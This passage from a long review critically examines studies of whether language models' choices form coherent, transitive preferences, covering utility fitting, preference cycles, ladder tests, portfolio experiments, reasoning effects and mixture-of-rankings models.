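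We also don't know which triples went into the sample. The researchers may have used only triples whose three pairs they had already asked about. If they had chosen 7% of pairs at random, only about 7,700 of the 20.7 million triples would qualify. The actual procedure favours pairs with similar utilities, so these triples would probably contain more close comparisons, and therefore more cycles, than random triples with fresh questions.

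The procedure's optional last step could bias the count more seriously. When the fitted utilities predict an answer with high confidence, the researchers can fill it in without asking the language model. Cycles would be artificially rare in triples that included such answers, because the fitted utilities can't produce a majority cycle. It's unclear from the paper whether the cycle count used them.

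Even if only 1% of all triples formed cycles, these 500 outcomes would contain about 207,000 cycles. If they came from noise, many would disappear when the model was asked again, but a trader needs only one lasting cycle to exploit the model.

### Answers that follow the letter

For some pairs of outcomes, a model picks the same letter whichever outcome it labels. GPT-4o chose "A" when the options were $3,000 and a car, and again when the researchers swapped them. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was raised to $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was lowered to $1,000. Among pairs where the models showed no strong preference, GPT-4o tended to choose "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly tended to choose "B".

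Mazeika and colleagues argue in Appendix G of the February 2025 version that always picking one letter is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. They therefore average over both orders of the options, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 split. They show that this averaging markedly improves how well the fitted utilities predict held-out choices across a wide range of models. They also report that these order effects become rarer in larger models.

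The averaging seems reasonable if the aim is to find out how a model values the outcomes. But the evidence doesn't show that a model favors a letter because it is indifferent. Suppose a model has a fixed bias towards "A", equivalent to a small bonus for whichever outcome comes first. It would pick "A" whenever the outcomes were close in value and ignore the letter when they were far apart, as GPT-4o did with the car. Averaging would improve the fit in this case too. Under both explanations the outcomes are close in value, but a biased model may still slightly prefer one of them.

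To see how averaging affects the cycle rate, consider a model that always answers "A". If researchers ask about each pair once, with the options in random order, the order decides every winner and 25% of triples form cycles. If they ask in both orders, every pair is a tie, and whether a triple counts as a cycle depends on how the researchers break ties.

Averaging also hides order effects that a trader could exploit by choosing which option to list first. A model that behaves like GPT-4o with the car might swap $3,000 for the car when the car is option A, then swap the car back when the money is option A. If it also paid a small fee for each swap, it would lose money even though its averaged answers contain no cycle. The researchers didn't test this.

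### Other changes to the prompt

They did test whether other changes to the prompt alter the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed the spacing and capitalization, added typos, reworded the question and replaced A and B with labels such as "Red" and "Blue". They also put the questions after long software-engineering tasks. In each case the new utilities correlated strongly with the original ones.

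Utilities can correlate highly across hundreds of outcomes even if many individual choices flip. For example, utilities measured at different temperatures correlated at above 0.99. If utilities follow a bell curve, two sets that correlate at exactly 0.99 still order roughly 4.5% of pairs differently. At 0.95, they order about 10% differently. The checks also don't show whether the cycle rate changes with the wording, because they compare utilities.

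### Lotteries, free answers and internal scores

A utility function that only ranks outcomes doesn't describe how a model handles risk. To test this, Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries to the options, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices, then compared it with the probability-weighted average utility of its possible results. For example, if $100 has a utility of 0.6 and nothing has a utility of −0.4, the lottery should have a utility of 0.1. If the estimate is 0.5, the error is 0.4.

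The errors shrank as MMLU scores rose, even when the question left the probabilities unstated. For example, in capable models, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average utility of each Democratic candidate winning, weighted by their chances.

This result is surprising because the spacing of Thurstonian utilities comes from how consistently the model picks one outcome over another, and nothing in the fit forces that spacing to work for lotteries. For the same reason, a large error doesn't prove that a model is irrational about risk, because its choices between lotteries might fit expected utility with differently spaced utilities.

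The researchers also asked questions without a list of options, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. They then checked how often the model's answer was the option with the highest utility, as inferred from its choices. This happened more than 60% of the time for the largest models and 36.6% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model.

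These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many options each question had. A model choosing at random among ten paintings would match 10% of the time, but one choosing among three would match 33% of the time. The measure also counts choosing the second-best painting as a complete miss, even if it is nearly as good as the best. Still, the match shows that the rankings carry over, at least partly, to a different kind of question.

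The study also looked for utilities inside the models. The researchers gave a model one outcome at a time, recorded its internal activations, and trained a linear predictor (a probe) to estimate that outcome's μ and σ. In small models, the probe predicted choices little better than chance. In larger ones, it was nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to the answers. Each outcome was presented without a letter or a rival option beside it, so this is some evidence that larger models attach a score to the outcome itself, as a random utility model requires. It doesn't show that the models use this score when they choose.

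### Choices without consequences

All the study's results depend on one fixed list of 500 outcomes that the researchers selected. The list ranges from kayaks to asteroid strikes, so it probably contains few triples like Mr. S.'s three jobs, and random sampling would seldom find them. The study therefore estimates how often cycles occur among these outcomes. A researcher who designed options to provoke cycles could get a much higher rate from the same models.

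The choices are also hypothetical. A model that picks an option doesn't receive it and has no reason to expect it. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a related problem: the prompts don't specify the rest of the state of the world, which makes models harder to compare. For example, a model that believes cancer has already been cured might put a low value on news of a cure. A single model might also assume different backgrounds in different questions, which would add noise to its choices and perhaps some cycles.

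Later evidence makes it harder to assume that such rankings govern behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, on outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic, but the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour.

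The February 2025 study didn't include trades either. No model had to give up something it held or pay a fee, so the results don't show whether a model with cyclic preferences would pay to trade around the cycle. Many of the outcomes, such as a fall in global poverty, couldn't be traded.

Mazeika and colleagues write that GPT-4o is willing to trade off roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They computed this exchange rate from the model's answers by fitting a curve to the utilities of different numbers of lives in each country, then finding the numbers at which the curves gave equal utility. The model never accepted or refused an exchange at that rate.

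## Whether scale or reasoning makes choices coherent

Later studies have run harder tests of the claim that larger models choose more coherently. Some use options that differ in small, controlled steps, and some compare the same model with and without a reasoning mode, in which it writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. All of them find that choices are far from random, but they disagree about whether size matters and how much reasoning helps, largely because they measure coherence differently.

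### An improved option that loses

Suppose a model prefers a kayak (A) to $500 (B), and a better kayak (A+) to the plain one. It should then prefer the better kayak to $500. If it takes the $500 instead, its choices form a preference cycle: A+ over A, A over B, and B over A+.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, looked for reversals like this. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 rewrite each one at seven levels, with the original in the middle, three worse versions and three better ones. They call each set of seven a ladder and kept 100 ladders after several checks. Each model then chose between every level and each of 30 fixed statements, ten times with the level as option A and ten times as option B.

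Each pairing of a ladder with a statement produces a curve of seven win rates. The curve passes the main test, strict monotonicity, if the win rate never falls from one level to the next. Each model produces 3,000 curves, and a coherent chooser should pass on nearly all of them. The average pass rate was 59.5%.

The table also gives the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend, meaning the model tended to pick the ladder option more often at higher levels.

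| Model | Curves that pass, reasoning off | Curves that pass, reasoning on | Upward trend, reasoning off | Upward trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
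| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Mistral Small | | 59.8% | | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | | 81.5% | |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | | 83.6% | |
| GLM-4.5 base | 10.1% | | 87.4% | |

The evidence that reasoning helps is clearest in OpenAI's GPT-5.4, where it raises the pass rate by 33 points for the smallest of the three sizes, 20 for the middle one and 17 for the largest. The smallest model with reasoning also passes more often than the largest without it. Larger models do not consistently do better. Mini passes more often than the full GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model without reasoning, does about as well as the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

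Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't come from scale and that reasoning matters more. They suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, might make the small model more coherent, but they didn't test this. Their comparison of sizes within a family uses only three models, whose parameter counts OpenAI hasn't published.

The evidence that reasoning helps also depends heavily on GPT-5.4. Reasoning raised the pass rate by 4 points for Opus 4.6 and 2 points for Nemotron, and lowered it by 9 points for GLM-4.5. The average change outside the GPT-5.4 family was therefore about zero.

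Two features of the set-up make even the GPT-5.4 gains harder to interpret. The reasoning runs used a different prompt, which told the model to take its time, so some of the gain may come from the prompt. The researchers also capped the output of these runs at 150 to 200 tokens (pieces of words), compared with 3,000 for the other models' reasoning runs. If the cap covered hidden reasoning too, it left room for only a few sentences. The researchers excluded unreadable responses, which would include any cut off before giving an answer, and the paper doesn't report how many there were.

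### What a failed curve means

The strict test fails a curve if any of its six steps between levels is a dip, so the pass rate understates how well models do at each step. If dips were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean a dip at about 8% of steps. On the same assumption, GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning would dip at about 20% of steps and Opus 4.6 with reasoning at about 4%.

A dip doesn't always mean a cycle, either. Suppose a model picks the better kayak over the plain one 98% of the time, the plain kayak over $500 90% of the time, and the better kayak over $500 only 80% of the time. The curve fails because the win rate against $500 is lower for the better kayak, but the majority choices still rank the better kayak first, the plain one second and the money third. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the better kayak to beat the $500 at least as often as the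 larger of the other two rates, here 98%. It satisfies the weak version, which requires only that the better kayak win at least half the time. The majority choices form a cycle only if the better kayak's win rate against the $500 falls below 50%.

Ajayi and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, so most win rates should be close to 0%, 50% or 100%. A fall from 100% to 0% means the model changed its answer in both orders, which completes a cycle, while a fall to 50% means it changed its answer in only one. The paper's appendix defines measures that would help separate serious reversals from slight ones, but the results tables don't include them.

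Running the models at temperature zero also makes the failures more informative, because it removes most of the sampling noise. A model that gave each outcome a fixed score, with higher scores at higher levels, and picked the option with the higher score would pass on every curve. It would still pass if it added a fixed bonus for the letter "A", because raising the level could only turn losses into wins. Failures therefore suggest that an outcome's score depends on the statement beside it, unless the model disagrees with the order of the levels. Hosted models can vary a little even at temperature zero, but probably not enough to explain failure rates of 40% or more.

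The shift could also be tiny, because at temperature zero a slight change in a close comparison can reverse every answer. Ajayi and colleagues interpret win rates near 0 and 1 as decisive commitments, but a nearly indifferent model would produce them too.

The test can also be too lenient, because flat curves pass. A model that always answered "A" would win exactly half the trials at every level and score 100%, even though its answers had nothing to do with the options. This is a concern for Opus 4.6, which has the highest pass rates among the GPT-5.4, Nemotron and Opus models but also the flattest curves and the fewest upward trends. Across all 16 combinations of model and reasoning mode, the correlation between the pass rate and the share of upward trends is about −0.54, so models that pass more often tend to respond less to the levels.

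Reasoning reduced the share of upward trends in all six models tested with and without it. The share fell by 9 points for GPT-5.4 Nano, 12 for Mini and 11 for the full model. If that entire drop came from failing curves that became flat, it would account for 9 of Nano's 33 points of improvement, 12 of Mini's 20 and 11 of the full model's 17. At least some of the improvement is probably real, especially for Nano, but the reported gains may overstate it.

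The trend test treats the 20 trials for each pair as independent evidence, although ten of them are near copies of one answer. If a model loses at the first six levels and wins in one order at the seventh, that single changed answer will produce a significant trend.

The researchers also tested whether the level helps predict choices they had held out. They fitted a formula that uses the level and the identity of the comparison statement, then scored its predictions on a scale where 50% is guesswork and 100% is perfect. The average was 91.8%, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the levels. Reasoning raised the score by 9 points for Nano and by 2 to 3 points for the two larger models. But part of each score comes from knowing which statements are hard to beat, and the shuffled scores also changed with reasoning. Relative to the shuffled scores, reasoning raised the score by about 2.5 points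 for Nano and 4 points for the full GPT-5.4, and lowered it by about 1 point for Mini.

A third measure is how closely each curve fits a smooth rise or fall. It averages 0.93 out of 1, so most failing curves have a clear overall direction and a few local dips. But a steadily falling curve also scores 1, so a high score doesn't show that the direction is right.

GLM-4.5 base, a model trained only to predict text, passes on 10.1% of curves. The paper's appendix suggests that its choices follow a strong trend in the wrong direction, which is hard to reconcile with an upward trend on 87.4% of its curves. The low pass rate may come from the scoring. The researchers read this model's word probabilities directly instead of collecting answers, and exact probabilities almost never tie, so a tiny fall that wouldn't show up in the other models' answers could fail a curve here. The 10.1% is still well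 above chance, because seven untied values in random order would be in rising order only once in 5,040 cases.

### Ladders that a language model checked

The results also depend on whether the higher levels really are better. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 checked 146 candidate ladders by comparing every pair of levels within a ladder, ranking all seven levels at once, and examining each step for unintended changes. A ladder had to pass all three checks.

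The step check was lenient. GPT-5.5 judged each of a ladder's six steps ten times. Under the statistical thresholds, a step was clean only if at least nine verdicts were favourable, and a major suspect only if all ten were unfavourable. The researchers dropped a ladder if four or more steps were major suspects, so they could keep one with three steps that GPT-5.5 had faulted every time. Only nine ladders were clean throughout, while 115 were inconclusive and stayed eligible, so at least 91 of the final 100 must have been inconclusive.

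The tested models also compared the levels directly, and on average they picked the higher level 97% of the time. If a model prefers the fifth level to the fourth, the fact that the fifth level changed two things at once doesn't justify a cycle. This evidence is weaker for some models. GPT-5.4 with reasoning agreed with every comparison in 85 of the 100 ladders, but GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning did so in only 24, so some of Nano's failures may reflect disagreement about the order. Counting only the steps where a model agrees with the order would remove this doubt.

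Another complication is that Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders. Opus has the highest pass rate in the table, and its wording may suit it better than it suits other models. The researchers also left out sums of money from $1 to $100 million because these outcomes differ only in quantity, though they would have made the simplest ladder and needed no judge.

Ajayi and colleagues also found that coherence varies by topic. Without reasoning, models passed on 38% of curves about personal freedom and 68% of those about life and species; with reasoning, they passed on 39% and 89%. They argue that training text contains disagreement about religion and personal freedom, and that the models reproduce it. That is plausible, but the final set contains only one ladder on religion, three on personal freedom and four on life and species, so one badly written ladder could change these averages a lot.

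### Consistent rankings, weak preferences

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports a different result about model size. The experiment offered 12 models pairs of investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of risk. One portfolio might offer 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

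These portfolios resemble Mr. S.'s three jobs because each has two features that can conflict. Higher return corresponds to salary, and lower risk to rank. If language models were prone to his kind of cycle, it should appear in their choices among portfolios.

The researchers took triples in which a model chose a over b and b over c, and checked whether it also chose a over c. A model that chose at random would pass half the time. Eleven of the 12 models passed at least 95.7% of the time, and four passed every time. Claude 4.5 Haiku passed 85.7% of the time, although the paper's text gives 95.7% as the lowest score. About a third of the comparisons were easy because one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk.

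For models with public weights, the researchers could read the scores behind the answers. They averaged each comparison over both orders of the options and recorded which portfolio scored higher, however small the difference. This separates the ranking from the strength of the preference, which sampled answers can't do. They also estimated a scale factor, κ, which measures how much the score rises for each one-point advantage in utility (equal to one percentage point of return).

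The table uses their estimates for two families of models. The last column is a calculation for three portfolios whose utilities are five points apart, assuming the model samples one answer per pair and has no bias towards either letter.

| Model | κ | Triples without a cycle | Chance of a cycle in three sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 99.4% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 100% | 16% |
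| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 95.7% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 | 98.3% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 8B has an almost perfectly consistent ranking, yet its sampled answers would form cycles nearly as often as coin flips. In both families, the larger model has a slightly more consistent ranking and much stronger preferences. Researchers who counted cycles in single answers would have seen coherence rise steeply with size, even though most of the change was in how decisively the models chose. This is direct evidence that small models have a ranking but follow it with more noise, a possibility that Mazeika and colleagues' data left open.

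This evidence is only partial, because the pattern doesn't hold across all 12 models. GPT-4o has a lower κ than the smaller GPT-4o Mini, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet has a lower κ than Claude 4.5 Haiku, although Sonnet's ranking is much more consistent. Slightly rewording the prompt also changed one model's share of cycle-free triples by up to 10 points, more than most of the differences between models.

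The paper tests five further conditions that a stable utility function should meet. The models did well on three. Most put nearly all their probability on the permitted letters, every model always favoured a portfolio that was better on both features, and preferences changed smoothly as a portfolio's figures went from bad to good. The models did badly when the two portfolios were identical, because most of them strongly favoured one letter.

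They also did badly when the researchers added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, which shouldn't affect the odds between the original two. The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the odds stayed the same and 0.5 means they changed by a factor of three. The models' averages ran from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B. So the odds between two options depend on what else is on the list, which fits the failures Ajayi and colleagues found at temperature zero. With portfolios, the extra option changed the strength of a preference much more often than its direction.

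### Reasoning as calculation

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found a more consistent benefit from reasoning. They tested small models from several families, including Qwen3, Olmo3 and Llama 3.1, on the four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Models that reasoned before answering met the conditions more often than models that didn't, across families and sizes.

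To test completeness, the researchers asked each question with its options in both orders and counted a changed answer as a failure, so this test partly measures sensitivity to order. For transitivity, they asked about every pair in a set of three options. For continuity, they offered a choice between $20 for certain and a gamble paying either $30 or $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. A consistent model should switch to the gamble once and never switch back. For independence, they checked whether mixing the same third gamble into both options reversed the choice.

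In the continuity and independence tests, the prompt told the model to maximise its monetary gain, so the questions have correct answers. The gamble between $30 and $10 is worth more than $20 on average whenever the chance of $30 exceeds 50%, and a model can work this out. Better scores with reasoning show that the model calculates more reliably, but they don't show that it has more coherent preferences of its own.

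The transitivity test left the model more freedom, though some of its questions asked for a moral judgement. One set compared telling a lie that saves a life, telling the truth and causing a death, and staying silent and causing a death. The prompt asked which option was morally better. A model can give a consistent moral ranking of these options without having its own preferences among them.

The same distinction applies to models that developers use to judge which of two written answers is better. If a judge's verdicts form a cycle, it has made a grading error or weighed different qualities each time. It doesn't own the answers and has no reason to pay for one, so a trader couldn't pump money out of it. Cycle rates from judging tasks are therefore poor estimates of how often a model's own preferences form cycles, and GPT-5.5's checks of the ladders are evidence about the ladders, not about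 what GPT-5.5 would choose for itself.

Tak and colleagues also had models choose, without a stated goal, between sure amounts of $10 to $100 and gambles worth 5% to 15% more or less on average. Without reasoning, the models' choices often barely changed with the value of the gamble. With reasoning, Qwen3 4B switched sharply to the gamble once it was worth more on average. An agent that always picks the higher average payoff is following a utility function, so it can't have a strict preference cycle over gambles for money. Reasoning may therefore make choices coherent by letting a model apply a formula where one exists. No formula exists for choosing between a kayak and a change in election law, which may be why the gains in the ladder study were less even.

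A model's written reasoning doesn't always determine its answer. In one example, Qwen3 8B had to choose between $20 and $30. It reasoned that an AI can't receive money, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", and then chose the $30.

Good scores on the four conditions did not rule out inconsistent prices either. The researchers asked for the lowest price at which a model would sell an item such as a mug, and separately for the highest price it would pay to buy one. On average, every tested model gave a lower selling price than buying price, whereas people usually do the opposite. A model that acted on such prices would sell the mug and then buy it back for more. However, the models only stated these prices in separate prompts and did not trade anything.

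*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that, in its portfolio experiment, asking four small models to explain their reasoning first increased their bias towards one position in the list. In Llama 3.1 8B, the advantage of the first option grew from the equivalent of about 4.5 percentage points of return to about 14, even though its preferences between portfolios also became stronger. The ladder study averaged over both orders, so its pass rates couldn't have shown a change like this. The portfolio experiment didn't measure whether reasoning changed the number of cycles.

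### Training a model towards one utility function

Developers could also try to train a model directly to be coherent. The portfolio researchers did this with Llama 3.1 8B, using a formula that sets utility equal to the expected return minus a penalty for risk. For each pair of portfolios, they adjusted the model until the gap between its scores for the two letters matched the gap in utility.

Their full training objective also has a term for cycles. If a model favours A over B by one point and B over C by two, it should favour A over C by three, and the term penalises any departure from this sum. The paper's description of the training examples doesn't mention any such triples, so it's unclear whether the term had an effect.

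The researchers trained one version of the model to be almost indifferent to risk and another to be more cautious. On portfolios held out of training, the first version formed no cycles, and the second formed cycles in five of 120 triples. The untrained model had already formed cycles in fewer than 1% of triples, so training did little for the cycle rate. It helped much more with the model's other failures. The untrained model treated identical portfolios unequally, while the trained versions treated them almost equally and closely matched their intended attitudes to risk.

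These results show that training can give a model a chosen utility function for one narrow kind of decision. The researchers didn't test whether the trained models became more consistent in decisions other than portfolio choices.

### The same models under different tests

A few models appear in more than one study, which helps explain the conflicting results. Llama 3.1 8B formed almost no cycles over portfolios but failed on 40% of its ladder curves. GPT-4o formed no cycles over portfolios, but Mazeika and colleagues put its cycle probability at 2.5% for their 500 outcomes. Since the models are the same, the differences must come from the options or the method.

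Both probably contribute. A portfolio is two numbers, and a single formula can rank every portfolio in the experiment. An outcome described in a sentence has many features, and a different comparison can make a different feature important. The studies also count failures differently, since a triple of portfolios gives a model one chance to fail and a ladder curve gives it six. "Monotonicity" also means different things in the two studies. For portfolios, it meant choosing the better of two options directly, and every model scored 100%. The closest equivalent in the ladder study is the direct comparison of levels, on which the average was 97%.

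The findings on scale conflict less than they appear to. Mazeika and colleagues compared models of very different sizes on how well one ranking fits a wide range of outcomes. Ajayi and colleagues tested few very small models and measured whether fine distinctions hold when the comparison changes. Models can become more decisive with size while their fine distinctions remain unreliable. The ladder results do count against the stronger claim that the largest models have a settled value for each outcome that stays the same from one choice to the next.

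The evidence that reasoning makes choices more coherent is strongest where a model can calculate an answer. It is mixed where the model has to weigh unlike things. There, reasoning produced large gains in GPT-5.4 but little or no gain in the other models tested both with and without it.

The studies also cover different model generations. The portfolio experiment included proprietary models as old as GPT-4o, and Tak and colleagues used small open models. The newest OpenAI models tested are the GPT-5.4 family, in versions from March 2026, and the newest Anthropic models are Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5 served only as the judge of the ladders.

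## Repeated sampling: random noise or several rankings

Asking each question many times removes most cycles caused by random errors. It also gives researchers a rate for each pair, such as "A over B in 90% of answers", so they can check whether the rates fit one ranking.

The number of repeats an experiment needs depends on how close the choice rates are to 50%. Suppose a model has a weak preference cycle, picking A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each. With ten answers per pair, all three majorities match these preferences in only about half of experiments. With a hundred, they almost always do.

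### What the rates have to satisfy

If a model picks A over B and B over C more than half the time each, weak stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least as often as the larger of the other two rates. A model that picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, but A over C only 60% of the time, breaks the strong condition without forming a majority cycle.

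Some researchers also test whether the rates could come from a mixture of rankings, in which the model draws one at random for each answer, as Goldstein imagined. A mixture limits the possible rates, because any ranking that puts C above A must also put B above A or C above B. If the model puts B above A in 10% of draws and C above B in 10%, it can put C above A in at most 20%. It must then pick A over C at least 80% of the time, so a rate of 60% rules out a mixture.

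| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Strong | Mixture | Cycle in three single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 80% | Yes | No | Yes | 17% |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | No | No | No | 73% |

A model can meet either the weak or the mixture condition while breaking the other. The table also shows why single answers mislead. Rates of 90%, 90% and 60% produce a cycle in 33% of single-answer tests, more often than coin flips would, even though the majority preferences form a consistent ranking. Cycles are just as common with rates of 67%, 67% and 33%, where the majority preferences are themselves cyclic.

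### Three consistent rankings that produce a cycle

A model can produce the rates of two thirds if it has three rankings, each consistent in itself, and uses each a third of the time.

| Ranking in use | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| **Majority** | A, 2 in 3 | B, 2 in 3 | C, 2 in 3 |

This is the Condorcet paradox behind Goldstein's circular model, reduced to the three rankings that cause it. Repeated sampling would produce a stable majority cycle here, and the same cycle at the same rates in a model that had a circular preference and followed it two thirds of the time. So no number of repeated pairwise questions can distinguish these two models.

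When all three questions share one draw, a model that draws one ranking and applies it to all three never forms a cycle, while a model with a weak circular preference forms a cycle in a third of cases if its errors are independent.

### Seven models on four tasks

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open-weight models, from OLMo 3 7B to Qwen 3.6 35B, on four tasks. Each model picked the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two US cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task has 50 items, giving 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. The researchers asked about every pair repeatedly, in four wordings and both orders, and labelled the options with random letters. The answers are judgements or statements of fact, so a cycle among them doesn't mean that the model's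 desires are cyclic.

To measure how badly a triple breaks the strong condition, they first order its items as A, B and C by average win rate against all the other items. They then subtract the rate for A over C from the larger of the rates for A over B and B over C, counting a negative result as zero. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time, this deficit is 0.3. They average the deficit over the triples.

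Random slips alone produce some deficit. If the true rates were all 90% and a researcher collected 20 answers per pair, the measured deficit would still average about 0.05. Chawla and colleagues therefore simulated the answers a noisy ranking would produce. They fitted a curve in which an item's chance of winning never falls as its lead in average win rate grows. They then drew as many simulated answers from the curve as the real model had given and recomputed the deficit. They repeated this 1,000 times and checked how often the simulated deficit was at least as large as the real one.

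They rejected the noisy ranking for nearly every combination of model and task when they pooled all wordings and orders. But a model that judges jokes differently when the prompt casts it as a comedian could fail this pooled test while being consistent under each wording. So they ran the test again within each of the eight combinations of wording and order. They rejected the noisy ranking in all eight for each of the 27 combinations of model and task that they report.

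The deficits are small on average. They exceed those in the simulations by between 0.0002, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, and 0.092, for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, with a median of 0.03. The rate for A over C therefore typically falls short by three percentage points more than noise would explain. Some triples have much larger deficits. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete, which is a cycle.

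Chawla and colleagues' test assumes that every item has the same amount of noise, so it doesn't support their broad conclusion that no single utility function, however noisy, can explain such answers. The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted gives each item its own noise level, and it can break the strong condition with a single ranking. Suppose $4,000 has a utility of 0.5, $3,000 has 0 and a car has −0.5, with noise levels of 0.1 for the money and 2 for the car. The model then picks $4,000 over $3,000 almost always, $3,000 over the car 60% of the time, and $4,000 over the car 69% of the time. The strong condition requires that last rate to be nearly 100%.

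A majority cycle is better evidence against a single ranking. The Thurstonian fit cannot produce one, and *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) shows that a random utility model with equal noise cannot either. The triple with the athlete, the executive and the old woman is therefore a problem for both models, but unequal noise alone might explain an average deficit of three points.

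### Counting the rankings

Chawla and colleagues propose that the models mix several rankings, and they fitted a statistical model to find out how many. It starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a strength, so that an item of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 in three out of four comparisons. Their version has up to five separate sets of strengths, called components. The probability of choosing item i over item j is

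P(i over j) = Σ πₖ × [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × sᵢₖ / (sᵢₖ + sⱼₖ) ]

where the sum runs over the components k. The weight πₖ is the chance of using component k, αₖ is the share of its answers that are coin flips, and sᵢₖ is the strength of item i in that component.

Since some components may have tiny weights, the researchers report an effective number of components, which is 1 if one component has all the weight and 3 if three have a third each. The fit to people's answers to the car dilemmas has three components with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, so the effective number is about 2.6. The largest component corresponds to sparing children and pregnant women, and the next to sparing doctors and executives.

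On the same dilemmas, the language models' effective number of rankings runs from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Gemma 4's single ranking resembles the largest human component. DeepSeek-R1's figure is doubtful because it is close to the limit of five that the researchers set, and in their tests on artificial data the method recovered up to four components well but did worse with five.

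To check whether the extra components improve predictions, they also left out all the answers on a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest, and predicted the missing answers. The mixture did as well as or better than a single set of strengths in most cases, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives. This supports some departure from the usual one-ranking fit, but it doesn't show that the language model has several rankings and switches between them.

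There are three reasons for caution. The researchers fitted the mixture to answers pooled over all wordings and both orders, so a component could stand for one way of phrasing the question. They also note that their method can't separate several rankings from noise that is correlated between items. Finally, several rankings can't explain the results for eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, where the fitted mixture has only one component but the answers fail the test against a noisy ranking. For example, OLMo 3 7B has a single component on half-lives and one of the largest excess deficits, at 0.077.

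A second component may reflect confusion about a fact rather than a second system of values, as the city task shows. In DeepSeek-R1 14B's largest component, Denver ranks 41st by size among the 50 cities, while in two others, with a combined weight of 41%, it ranks third. Denver is the 19th-largest US city, so the model seems to be persistently confused about its size.

### Ten Llama models and five sets of gambles

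Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, reached a more favourable result with ten Meta models, six from Llama 2 and four from Llama 3. Half were base models, and the rest were chat or instruct versions, which Meta had trained further to follow requests.

The models chose between gambles from experiments on people. A set has five gambles, for example from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Like Mr. S.'s jobs, these could lead someone to choose in a cycle. They might take the larger prize between neighbouring gambles, ignoring a 1 in 24 difference in the odds, but take the better odds between the first gamble and the last. Tversky reported in 1969 that some people do this, but Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reconsidered his data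 and argued that unambiguous evidence was still lacking.

Song and colleagues used five sets of gambles and six ways of writing them, and collected 20 answers per pair from each model, half in each order. They then calculated a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the answers if the rates must meet the weak condition, divided by their probability if any rates are allowed. They made a separate comparison using the mixture condition instead of the weak condition. They took a value above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity and a value below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it.

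Of 600 Bayes factors, only 11 counted against transitivity, ten against the mixture condition and one against the weak condition. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The mixture condition was the best explanation in most cases.

That result is weaker evidence of orderly preferences than it looks, because a model with no preferences would pass too. With five gambles, a model can't break the mixture condition if every rate lies between a third and two thirds, however its preferences are arranged. A model that always answered "Gamble 1" would pass easily, because its rate on every pair would be exactly 50% once the researchers combined the two orders.

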